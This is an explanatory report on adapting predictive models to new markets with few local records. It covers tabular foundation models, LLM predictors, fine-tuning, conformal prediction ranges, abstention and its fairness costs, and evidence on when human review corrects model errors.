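A user who has individual local records can use a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN. Its developers train it in advance on millions of tables, most of them artificial. To make each artificial table, a program generates a random set of causes and effects, produces rows from it, and picks one column as the label. The model receives the labels of some rows and predicts the rest. Over many tables, it learns a general procedure for making predictions from examples.

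The user gives TabPFN the labelled records from the target market together with the new cases, and it predicts all the new cases in one pass. Its predictions approximate an average over the many rules that could have produced those records, with the most weight on the rules that fit them best. When many rules fit equally well, averaging them keeps the predictions moderate, which plausibly explains why such a flexible model can work with few records. In the anaemia study, TabPFN ranked children best when there were fewer than about 200 local records.

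Tabular foundation models still perform worse under distribution shift when their examples come from the source market. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo et al., 2026) tested nine of them on three American prediction tasks, using source records as the examples. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 in the target populations. The drop was largest for predicting high blood lead levels in children from households at a different level of poverty, and smallest for predicting whether people in Southern states would vote.

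Models that Loza and colleagues classed as pretrained on real tables lost no less than models pretrained on artificial ones. The comparison is rough, because they put Google's TabFM in the real-table group while describing its training data as artificial. Adding many source records to the examples can also take too much memory. Two of the models could not run on the voting data, which had 37,548 training rows, for this reason.

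### Large language models as predictors

A large language model (LLM) can make predictions with no local examples, because its training text contains general knowledge about what the columns mean. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) gave several LLMs a description of the task, the column names and one row at a time. Across 32 real datasets, GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, had an average AUC of 0.71 to 0.72, depending on which table in the study is used, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for TabPFN with 16 labelled examples.

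The scoring can overstate how well a model given no examples would perform. Grushina and colleagues replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, because a backwards ranking becomes useful once it is reversed. But a user without local outcomes cannot know that the ranking is backwards. An LLM that wrongly treats frequent borrowing as a sign of reliability could therefore have an AUC of 0.6 in the study and 0.4 in use.

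The LLMs' advantage also disappeared in complex tables. Grushina and colleagues measured complexity by the number of independent ways the rows vary. When that number exceeds about nine, they recommend collecting data instead of relying on an LLM. LLMs did better on tables with free text, such as product reviews, where they outperformed the TabPFN model with 16 examples.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested how well an LLM learns from examples by putting whole training tables into a prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, without letting it run code. It scored about 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 is the best of eight classical methods. When the researchers spread the same data over more columns, the LLM was the only method whose accuracy fell. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better than guessing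 the most common class on most datasets.

The LLM had also memorized some well-known datasets. In two of them, it labelled cases of one class almost perfectly even when the prompt contained no examples of that class, so it could not have learned the class from the prompt. Good results on public data may therefore not carry over to a new lender's records.

In both studies, the LLMs worked without tools. An LLM that can run code could fit a logistic regression or call TabPFN, and its accuracy would then depend mainly on the method it chose. The LLM itself adds background knowledge, which may help it choose features or spot errors in units. When little has been written about a market, that knowledge probably comes mostly from other places, so relying on it is another form of transfer.

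### Fine-tuning: British hospital models in Vietnam

Fine-tuning takes a neural network trained on source data and continues training it on local records. The developer usually keeps each update to the network small and may change only the last layer, so that a few hundred records don't overwrite everything the network has learned.

*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared three ways of reusing a COVID-19 screening model across four British hospital trusts: leaving it unchanged, choosing a new cut-off with local data, and fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning worked best. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024) then tested a much harder transfer, to one hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Hanoi.

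The original model used data on more than 115,000 patients in Oxford. The researchers fine-tuned it on the earliest 20% of patients at each Vietnamese hospital (364 in Ho Chi Minh City and about 320 in Hanoi). They used the next 20% to choose a cut-off and tested the model on later patients. They also trained networks from scratch on the same local patients.

| Model | AUC, Ho Chi Minh City | AUC, Hanoi |
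|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| British model, fine-tuned at the same hospital | 0.707 | 0.650 |
| Trained only at the same hospital | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| British model, fine-tuned at the other hospital | 0.656 | 0.653 |
| Trained only at the other hospital | 0.608 | 0.639 |

The unchanged model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.82 at the British hospitals, but it was little better than chance in Ho Chi Minh City. There it flagged 91% of patients with COVID-19 but also 86% of those without it. A new cut-off would reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

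Data from a few hundred local patients was more useful than data from 115,000 Oxford patients. Adding the Oxford data through fine-tuning helped in Ho Chi Minh City, but in Hanoi the fine-tuned and local models performed too similarly to tell which was better. When models from one of the two Vietnamese hospitals were used at the other, the fine-tuned ones performed slightly better.

Differences between the Vietnamese and British patients probably explain much of the failure. The Vietnamese hospitals specialize in infectious diseases and received severe cases, so their patients without COVID-19 often had another serious infection. The British patients without COVID-19 included people with problems such as broken bones, who are much easier to distinguish from COVID-19 patients. COVID-19 was also more common in the Vietnamese data (65% to 75% of patients) than in the British test data (4% to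 12%). Correcting for this difference in base rates would have improved the predicted probabilities but not the ranking of patients.

Some of the Vietnamese records may also contain unit errors. One haemoglobin value was recorded as 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life, but 11 grams per decilitre would be normal for some patients. Checking units takes less work than fine-tuning and should be done first, because a network fine-tuned on uncorrected records can adapt to the errors.

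Developers can fine-tune tabular foundation models too. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) describes a way to adapt TabPFN to protect the group it serves worst. Across three transfers between American states, one version raised the worst-served group's average score from 64.2 to 68.3, but it lowered the group's score by 5.4 points in the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan. Another version raised the score in all three transfers, to an average of 76.9. Robust training in WhyShift did no better on average than ordinary training, so these gains need confirmation on more pairs of places.

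### What synthetic data can add

Synthetic data are artificial records or values that a program generates from real ones. The Vietnamese hospitals did not record several blood tests that British models normally use, so Yang and colleagues generated the missing values. They matched each Vietnamese patient to similar British patients and blended those patients' results.

With the generated values, the AUC of the British model without fine-tuning rose from 0.577 to 0.590 in Ho Chi Minh City and from 0.515 to 0.522 in Hanoi, though the change in Hanoi could easily be due to chance. After fine-tuning, the generated values brought no statistically significant gain.

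One would expect small gains, because the generated values describe what a British patient with similar readings would have had. They let the user run a model that requires those columns, but contain no new measurement of the Vietnamese patient.

Synthetic records have the same limit. If a lender generates records for 10,000 synthetic traders from source data with a 20% default rate, about 20% of those traders will default too, whatever the local default rate is. Generating the records from 50 local loans does not help either, because training a model on thousands of synthetic records would make the default rate among those 50 loans appear far more certain than it is.

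### Broad pretrained models or simple local ones?

A broad model is most useful when local records are very scarce. A model trained on 30 local loans has only about five defaults to learn from, while an imported or pretrained model already contains some information about how borrowers behave. Tabular foundation models reduce the need to choose between broad and local data, because they combine broad pretraining with purely local examples.

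A simple model trained only on local data avoids errors that data from a source market can introduce. Source data can make predictions worse than local data alone would, as they did for house prices in Zhuhai once 500 local sales were available. This risk grows with the difference between the markets and with the number of local records, since more local records leave less to gain from outside data. A logistic regression with a few well-chosen features is also easier for local staff to check.

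In *Generalized optimal parameter-transfer learning through Mallows-type model averaging*, Jiang, Li and Zhang average the predictions of a local model and several source models, choosing the weights by how well the average fits the local data. The measure of fit needs a correction, because the local model was built on those data and so fits them better than it would fit new data.

Suppose a local model with 10 coefficients, built from 50 house sales, has an average squared error of 80 on those sales, with prices in thousands of dollars. An imported model has an error of 112. If prices scatter randomly by about $10,000, the random variance is 100, and for a linear model the method adds 2 × 10 × 100/50 = 40 to the local model's error. This brings the local model's error to 120, so the imported model is better, and a mixture would probably be better than either.

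Jiang and colleagues show that, in large samples and under certain conditions, the weights go only to models that are informative about the target. That guarantee is weaker with 50 sales, because a poor source model can fit so few sales well by luck. The method needs only the coefficients from each source model, so the models' owners can keep the underlying records private.

With fewer than about 100 local outcomes, a lender usually cannot tell which of several adapted models is best. The evidence then favours the smallest correction, which is to adjust the model's intercept using a partially pooled default rate. With a few hundred outcomes, the lender can reasonably compare the corrected model with a tabular foundation model and a simple local regression, testing all three on outcomes that none of them used. If all three rank local cases poorly, a small random lending trial or a better local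 feature will probably help more than another adaptation method.

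## Can a model signal that a prediction is unreliable?

Even a well-adapted model will be wrong about some local cases, so its users need a warning when a prediction is doubtful. Most classifiers produce a confidence score that seems to provide one. The score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any outcome. If a model predicts a 3% risk that a borrower will default, its confidence is 97%, but if it predicts a 50% risk, its confidence is only 50%. However, confidence is least dependable for cases unlike the training data.

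### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar cases

Suppose a logistic regression has learned that the odds of repayment double with every extra $5 a customer spends on airtime each month. Customers in the training data spend up to $20 a month, and at $20 the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. In the target market, some shopkeepers buy $60 of airtime a month to resell. The training data included no customers like them, but the model gives them its most confident predictions, because it keeps doubling the odds until they reach 4,096 to 1, or 99.98%.

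*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of uncertainty in predictions, in the context of credit decisions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes. For example, two identical traders can borrow the same amount, and one may fall ill and default. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model and its data, and it is the only kind that more records reduce.

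A predicted probability does not separate randomness in the outcome from uncertainty due to limited data. If 20 of 100 traders in the training data defaulted, the model predicts 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If one of five defaulted, it also predicts 20%, but the standard error is 18 points. A developer can estimate the uncertainty due to limited data by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. But models trained on the same data may all extrapolate in the same way and produce similar wrong predictions.

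Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how classifiers' confidence changes as satellite images get worse. They tested 16 encoders, which are neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. On clear images, the classifiers were right 84% of the time, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 4 points on average. When the researchers added artificial cloud at five levels, accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level and 15% at the highest. Confidence fell much less, so at the highest level it differed from accuracy by 32 to 82 points, depending on the encoder.

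The usual remedies did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on clear images, but that number was wrong for cloudy ones. Averaging five classifiers did not help enough either. A Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

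Cloud hides information, whereas images from a new country may be clear but show unfamiliar things, so these figures do not predict the loss in a new country. They do show that good calibration at home is little evidence of good calibration elsewhere. A model's confidence can also change little when information is missing. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), researchers removed two-thirds of the frames from videos before asking Google's Gemini about them, and its stated confidence changed only modestly.

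### Turning past errors into a range

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. It works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. Let a be the share of misses the user will accept, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. For house prices, the steps are:

1. Set aside n sales that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
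2. Predict the price of each one and record the size of the error, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Subtract this error from each new prediction to get the bottom of the range, and add it to get the top.

With 19 calibration sales, a 90% range uses the 18th smallest error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that error is $42,000 and the model values a new home at $200,000, the range is $158,000 to $242,000.

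The method works because, if the new sale comes from the same market as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest is therefore 18/20, or 90%. This holds even for a poor model, but its ranges will be wide.

The rank cannot be higher than n, the number of calibration cases, so a finite 90% range needs at least 9 cases and a finite 95% range at least 19. At these minimums, the range uses the largest error in the sample. With fewer cases, only an infinitely wide range would keep the guarantee.

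### What thin data do to the guarantee

The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples a valuer might have drawn. A valuer has only one sample, and if its errors happen to be small, the ranges for all later homes will be too narrow. The share of later homes whose price falls inside the range, called the coverage, follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is the rank from step 3. The table shows how much coverage varies for a nominal 90% range.

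| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | One sample in 20 gives coverage below |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 72% |
| 19 | 6.5 points | 77% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 83% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88% |

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that the average guarantee loses relevance when the calibration set is small. They propose a guarantee about the coverage of the particular set of ranges the user has. A simple way to get this kind of guarantee is to set the ranges using a higher-ranked error. With 50 calibration cases, using the 49th smallest error instead of the 46th gives more than 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. This makes the ranges wider, and that level of confidence requires at least 29 cases.

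The figures in the table also depend on calibration cases and new cases coming from the same market. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that coverage need not follow the beta distribution under distribution shift.

### How an average can hide a badly served district

Suppose 95% of the homes a valuer prices are in a city and 5% are in a rural district. If the predicted ranges contain the price of 92% of the city homes and 52% of the rural ones, overall coverage is the promised 90%, even though the ranges are wrong for almost half the rural homes.

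No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible kind of home unless its ranges are infinitely wide. A valuer can instead aim for 90% in each of several broad groups, such as districts. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) compared ways to do this using 26,362 sales of flats in Oslo in 2016 and 2017. The paper's main model valued 71% of flats to within 10% of the sale price, and ordinary 90% ranges covered close to 90% of sale prices across the city as a whole.

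Coverage was uneven within Oslo, however. When the researchers checked each city district on samples of 6,000 sales, they found that coverage was too low in the west, where flats cost more and the model's errors were larger, and too high in the east. They tried three local corrections:

- Calibrate each district separately, using only its own sales.
- Use only calibration sales within 1 kilometre of the home.
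- Use all calibration sales but give nearby ones more weight, then take the error below which 90% of the total weight lies. A sale 800 metres away counted half as much as one next door, and a sale 1,600 metres away one-sixteenth as much.

All three methods made coverage more even across districts. In simulations where error size changed quickly from street to street, the two distance-based methods did better than calibration by district.

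Local weighting suits Oslo because most flats there have many sales nearby. Hjort, Williams and Pensar (2024) studied the harder case of Norway as a whole in *Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market*. Their data covered 84,975 sales in 2015 across 286 municipalities, 167 of which had fewer than 100 sales. A single national prediction range ignores differences between places, but a separate range for each municipality would often have to be calculated from very few prediction errors.

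The researchers instead grouped municipalities whose past errors had a similar distribution, regardless of location, and calibrated each group as a whole. With a suitable number of groups, coverage in each municipality was closer to 90% on average than with either alternative. The gain was largest in municipalities with the fewest sales. Grouping by errors worked better than grouping neighbours, plausibly because two distant university towns can have more similar housing markets than a town and the countryside around it.

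Pooling can lower coverage in some municipalities, but only to a limited extent. If, for any size of error, the share of sales with smaller errors differs by at most 5 percentage points between municipalities in a group, expected coverage in each municipality is at least 85%. The valuer also has to choose the number of groups. In Norway, 10 to 20 groups usually worked best, but two standard rules for choosing the number suggested 2 to 4. A valuer without plenty of test sales could easily choose too few groups and miss much of the benefit.

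Quantile regression can also adapt the range to each home. It predicts a low and a high price instead of a single one, so homes that are harder to value get wider ranges. Used alone, it can give ranges that contain far too few of the actual prices, as Bastos and Paquette (2024) found with their data in *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions*. Conformal prediction corrects this by moving both ends outwards by an amount that depends on the calibration errors. In the Norwegian data, combining the two methods gave more even coverage than fixed-width ranges, despite using a single national calibration set.

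### When the calibration cases come from another market

A valuer entering a new market may have no local sales to calibrate with. Suppose flats make up 90% of sales in the source market but only 20% in the target market, and the rest are farmhouses. The table shows how often the model's error is below each of two limits.

| Error no larger than | Flats | Farmhouses | All source sales | All target sales |
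|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 95% | 45% | 90% | 55% |
| $60,000 | 100% | 87.5% | 98.75% | 90% |

Calibrating on source sales gives a range of $20,000 on either side of the prediction, which covers only 55% of target sales. Weighted conformal prediction multiplies the count of each calibration error by its importance weight, here 0.22 for a flat and 8 for a farmhouse. It then sets the range to the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, here $60,000. Under covariate shift, this restores 90% coverage in the target market.

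The new home's own weight also counts towards the total, as if its error were infinite, because its true error is still unknown. This matters when overlap is poor. With 50 calibration sales, 45 of flats and 5 of farmhouses, the weights add up to 50. A new farmhouse adds a weight of 8, which is 14% of the new total of 58. Since this is more than 10%, the 90% range is infinite. There are too few farmhouse sales to support a finite range.

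The method fails under concept shift. If local farmhouses vary more in condition, perhaps only 60% of the prediction errors for them are below $60,000. Coverage then falls to 68%, and the drop can't be detected from the homes' recorded features. Calibrating on a random sample of local sales avoids the problem, because the errors come from the target market. Fifty local sales can support a more trustworthy range than thousands of sales from elsewhere, even though the range's coverage will vary by about 4 points.

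The weights can also be wrong, because in practice a developer has to estimate them from the features of the two markets. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that if the shift is completely unknown, no useful method can guarantee coverage for a sample of fixed size. If a method guarantees at most 10% misses with 95% confidence, whatever the shift, then almost any given price, however absurd, must fall within its ranges for at least 85% of homes.

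PredSet-1Step's coverage guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate as the sample grows. For each candidate width, the method estimates how often outcomes in the target market would fall outside the range, using one model of the weights and another of the misses. It then picks the narrowest range whose estimated miss rate, plus a margin for sampling error, is within the allowed limit. The method reached its intended coverage on data about HIV risk in South Africa, where the source communities were urban and rural and the target communities lay on the edges of towns. HIV was far more common in some of these places than in others, but people with the same features seemed to have similar outcomes in both groups, so the test gives no evidence about how the method performs under concept shift.

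### Withholding doubtful predictions

Conformal prediction is less useful for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives a set of possible outcomes, and for many borrowers that set would be "repay or default", which does not help a lender decide. A lender can instead use abstention, which means withholding the automated prediction in doubtful cases and passing those cases to another process.

The system needs a measure of doubt and a threshold. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy. For a predicted probability p, it is

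entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the predicted probability is 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, the system withholds every prediction between about 32% and 68%.

A user can choose the threshold by checking how the error rate falls as the system decides fewer cases. The lender described earlier, which used four risk bands, had 1,000 finished loans, of which 150 defaulted. The table shows how often the prediction "this borrower will repay" would have been wrong if the lender had withheld it for the riskiest bands.

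| Bands decided automatically | Share of cases decided | Error among decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 100% | 15% |
| A, B and C | 75% | 9.3% |
| A and B | 50% | 6% |
| A only | 25% | 4% |

A lender that accepts an error of up to 10% would withhold predictions for band D. It could not have found this threshold from the model's own probabilities, which were half the true risks and implied an error of only 7.5% even if the lender withheld no predictions. The lender therefore needs local outcomes to set the threshold.

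### Abstention under distribution shift

Abstention reduces errors only if wrong predictions tend to have low confidence, and distribution shift weakens this link. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared abstention with an ideal version that always withholds the wrong predictions first. The tests included artificial shifts and a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system. Real abstention fell further behind the ideal as the shift grew.

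Temperature scaling improved calibration in that study but did not close the gap. For a yes-or-no prediction, it cannot change which cases have the lowest confidence, so a system that withholds the least confident tenth would withhold the same cases with or without it. Averaging several models did help, because it changes how the cases rank by confidence.

In the satellite tests, Lehmann and colleagues found that abstention could not remove confidently wrong predictions. It could also do little under the heaviest cloud, because when only 15% of predictions are right, withholding a tenth of all predictions can raise accuracy to 17% at most. With that many errors, a user has to stop using the model or replace it.

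A better measure of doubt can combine the model's confidence with the distance between a case and the training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* describes work by Heng and Soh (2025) in which such scores remained more reliable under covariate shift. With such a score, the shopkeepers who spend $60 on airtime would count as doubtful despite their 99.98% predictions. Distance would not help with traders who resemble those in the source market but default more often.

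*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that letting a model abstain can, in theory, get around the impossibility results described earlier. A guarantee that holds under any shift requires either assumptions about the two markets or leaving some cases undecided. In the construction where all target cases lie between the source cases, a model that always abstained would never be wrong, but it would also never decide anything. The guarantee is therefore valuable only if the two markets overlap enough.

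### Who goes without a decision

A model that withholds predictions when its confidence is low is most likely to do so for the cases its data cover least. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains that estimates for a small group are less certain because it has few records, so abstention based on confidence affects that group more.

Abstention can even worsen the remaining predictions for such a group. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) cites research by Jones and colleagues in which abstention improved overall accuracy but harmed some groups. A hypothetical example of a lender shows how this can happen.

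| | Salaried | Traders | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model decides every case | 90 (10%) | 35 (35%) | 125 (12.5%) |
| Predictions withheld | 45 (5%) | 60 (60%) | 105 (10.5%) |
| Errors among the rest | 60 of 855 (7%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 76 of 895 (8.5%) |

Withholding only one prediction in ten reduces the overall error by about a third. But most traders get no automated decision, and the model is wrong more often about those who do, because its confidence is a poor guide to which of its predictions about traders are correct. The overall figures in the last column show neither problem.

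When a model withholds a prediction, the outcome depends on the process that handles the case instead. Sargeant and colleagues point out that credit applicants from under-represented groups would face longer waits and the varying judgement of individual loan officers. They prefer to show the officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, though they consider it unproven that this improves decisions. If a lender has no staff to review the withheld applications, withholding a prediction has the same effect as refusing the applicant credit.

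Withholding predictions also leaves the next model just as uncertain about traders, unless the lender makes loans to a small random sample of the applicants whose predictions were withheld. The outcomes would show how often the model's predictions about traders are wrong, and the lender could use that error rate to set a separate threshold for them.

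## When does human review correct the errors?

Many organizations have a person check a model's doubtful predictions, or all of them. Their review can improve decisions if they know something missing from the data. A loan officer may have heard that the town's main factory is about to close, a health worker may know that several patients share one phone, and an appraiser may know the price of a sale that isn't in the public records.

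In the earlier example of traders and their stalls, a well-calibrated model predicts a 30% risk of default for every trader, because its data do not separate those with an established stall (20%) from those who have just started (40%). A lender with a limit of 25% therefore refuses them all. A loan officer who visits the stalls can find the safer half. If the officer judges every stall correctly, 20% of the approved loans will default. If the officer misjudges a quarter of the stalls of each kind, 25% will default, and any more mistakes will push the default rate above the lender's limit.

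### What decides whether an override helps

Overriding a yes-or-no prediction either corrects an error or creates one. Suppose a reviewer overrides 60% of a model's wrong predictions and 10% of its right ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 cases.

| | Model wrong in 10% of cases | Model wrong in 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 250 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 60 | 150 |
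| Errors the reviewer creates | 90 | 75 |
| Errors after review | 130 | 175 |

At these override rates, the same reviewer makes predictions from the more accurate model worse and predictions from the less accurate one better. Review introduces as many errors as it corrects when the model is wrong about 14% of the time. A reviewer therefore has more to correct when a model has lost accuracy in a new market, as long as the reviewer can still tell its wrong predictions from its right ones.

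Reviewers can trust a model too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a model's advice even when available information shows that it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias might override only 10% of the wrong predictions instead of 60%. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a model after seeing it make mistakes. A reviewer with this aversion might override 40% of the correct predictions.

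*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarizes earlier research on automation bias and algorithm aversion. Time pressure and complex tasks encourage automation bias, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces it. Giving people some control over the model's output reduces aversion. Researchers have mostly studied aversion in forecasts of behaviour, where even the best model makes many mistakes. A loan officer who sees each default in a low-risk group as the model's mistake may stop trusting the model, even if it was right that the group was low-risk.

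To override the model in the right cases, a reviewer needs information the model did not use, time to consider it, authority to act on it, and feedback on how past decisions turned out.

### When people with AI beat the better of the two

If a model with human review performs worse than the model alone or the reviewer alone, the organization would do better to use just one of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes this comparison using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation of performance.

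| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

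This supports using review in markets where a model has become less accurate than local staff, even if it outperformed experts in its source market. But the evidence is indirect, because the meta-analysis did not compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones. Its results also varied widely, and its participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its advice, made no significant difference on average. A warning next to an uncertain prediction may therefore improve a loan officer's decision less than one would hope.

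### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study whether staff notice wrong scores on the job. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, which a model computes from public records on the family. If the model puts a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The fault gave the model some wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of real entries in a family's records, so some calls got the wrong score.

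The researchers later recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers had investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Some calls needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss. Workers declined to investigate 34% of these calls, and 43% of those that the system had put in this category by mistake. When the displayed score was too high, workers clearly corrected for it only in the highest score band.

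The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

These workers had most of what a reviewer needs. They heard the call, could look up the family's correct records in another system, and could overrule the score. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed.

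A reviewer could also find this kind of fault because the correct records were still available. Reviewers could find a wrong unit or a misread field in a new market in the same way. Concept shift is harder to notice, because every field may be correct. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced staff can catch data errors, but weaker evidence that they can correct a model whose patterns don't hold locally.

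### Loan officers who can overrule a model

In lending, human judgement seems to add most where the model has little information about a borrower. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 firms that sold on credit and used a scoring company's model to decide how much credit to give each customer. Half of the firms, chosen at random, got a slider that let them raise or lower the model's recommended credit limit.

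Customers' later payments and credit scores improved more at the firms with the slider. The slider reduced credit risk only among customers with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts, and made no detectable difference for other customers. Where several lenders competed for a customer, firms with the slider took on more risk but also won more sales, which suggests that the firms had a goal the model did not include.

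This is encouraging for borrowers with thin files. But the model had data on nearly 500,000 customers, so the experiment does not show how well lenders correct a model that is new to a whole country. The experiment was also short, and Costello sits on the scoring company's advisory board.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines when loan officers add value at a Chinese small-business lender. The lender's model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit with their estimate of what the model's recommendations would have earned. The officers' decisions increased profit on 52% of loans but on average reduced it by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

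Officers did better when their notes included facts that are hard to put in a table, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or the reasons for a lawsuit. They did worse when they had personal ties to the applicant, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, lacked experience of the applicant's industry, or were probably tired. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation in profit than the facts in the notes did. These are correlations, and the study covers only approved loans, so it doesn't measure the effect of the officers' refusals.

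In July 2024, the lender began explicitly counting defaults in its officers' evaluations. After that, the facts in officers' notes added more value and personal ties did less harm, but complexity and fatigue did more harm. This suggests that holding officers responsible for outcomes helps only if they have time for the extra thought it requires. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found a similar problem at a large federal credit union, where using such hard-to-record facts led to worse loans when officers were busy.

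Two recent field experiments are more favourable to human involvement. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes one by Tian Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations rather than accept them automatically. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports the other, in which a banker at a large European savings bank had the final say over an AI's investment advice. The results went against the fear that human overrides would spoil good advice. Neither experiment shows how well staff would correct a model from another country.

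### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Staff who notice a problem can do little about it if the rules give them no say. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 Thai clinics where nurses used a Google system to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Google had trained the system on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones. But the nurses often had to take photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

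At first, every patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed the photograph showed no disease. The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected photograph alongside the patient's records. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work.

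Letting nurses make the final decision would not have solved the whole problem. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could read the photographs. Most felt able to recognize the disease but did not know how to judge its severity.

Even specialists may add little by checking every case. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in Thailand's national screening programme, compared the system with retina specialists who read the same photographs. When the system reported disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the specialists. When it reported no disease, it was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the specialists. The margins of error overlap, so the system was not clearly better. But a programme with few specialists would probably gain more by having them read the photographs the system rejects than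 by having them check every photograph.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Many governments let officials use algorithms only if a person oversees the decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that these policies assume abilities that most reviewers lack. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents and found three approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, protecting officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and requiring "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

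An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule by having someone approve every recommendation without thinking about it. The other two kinds depend on people being able to recognize bad advice, and Green cites evidence that they usually can't. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

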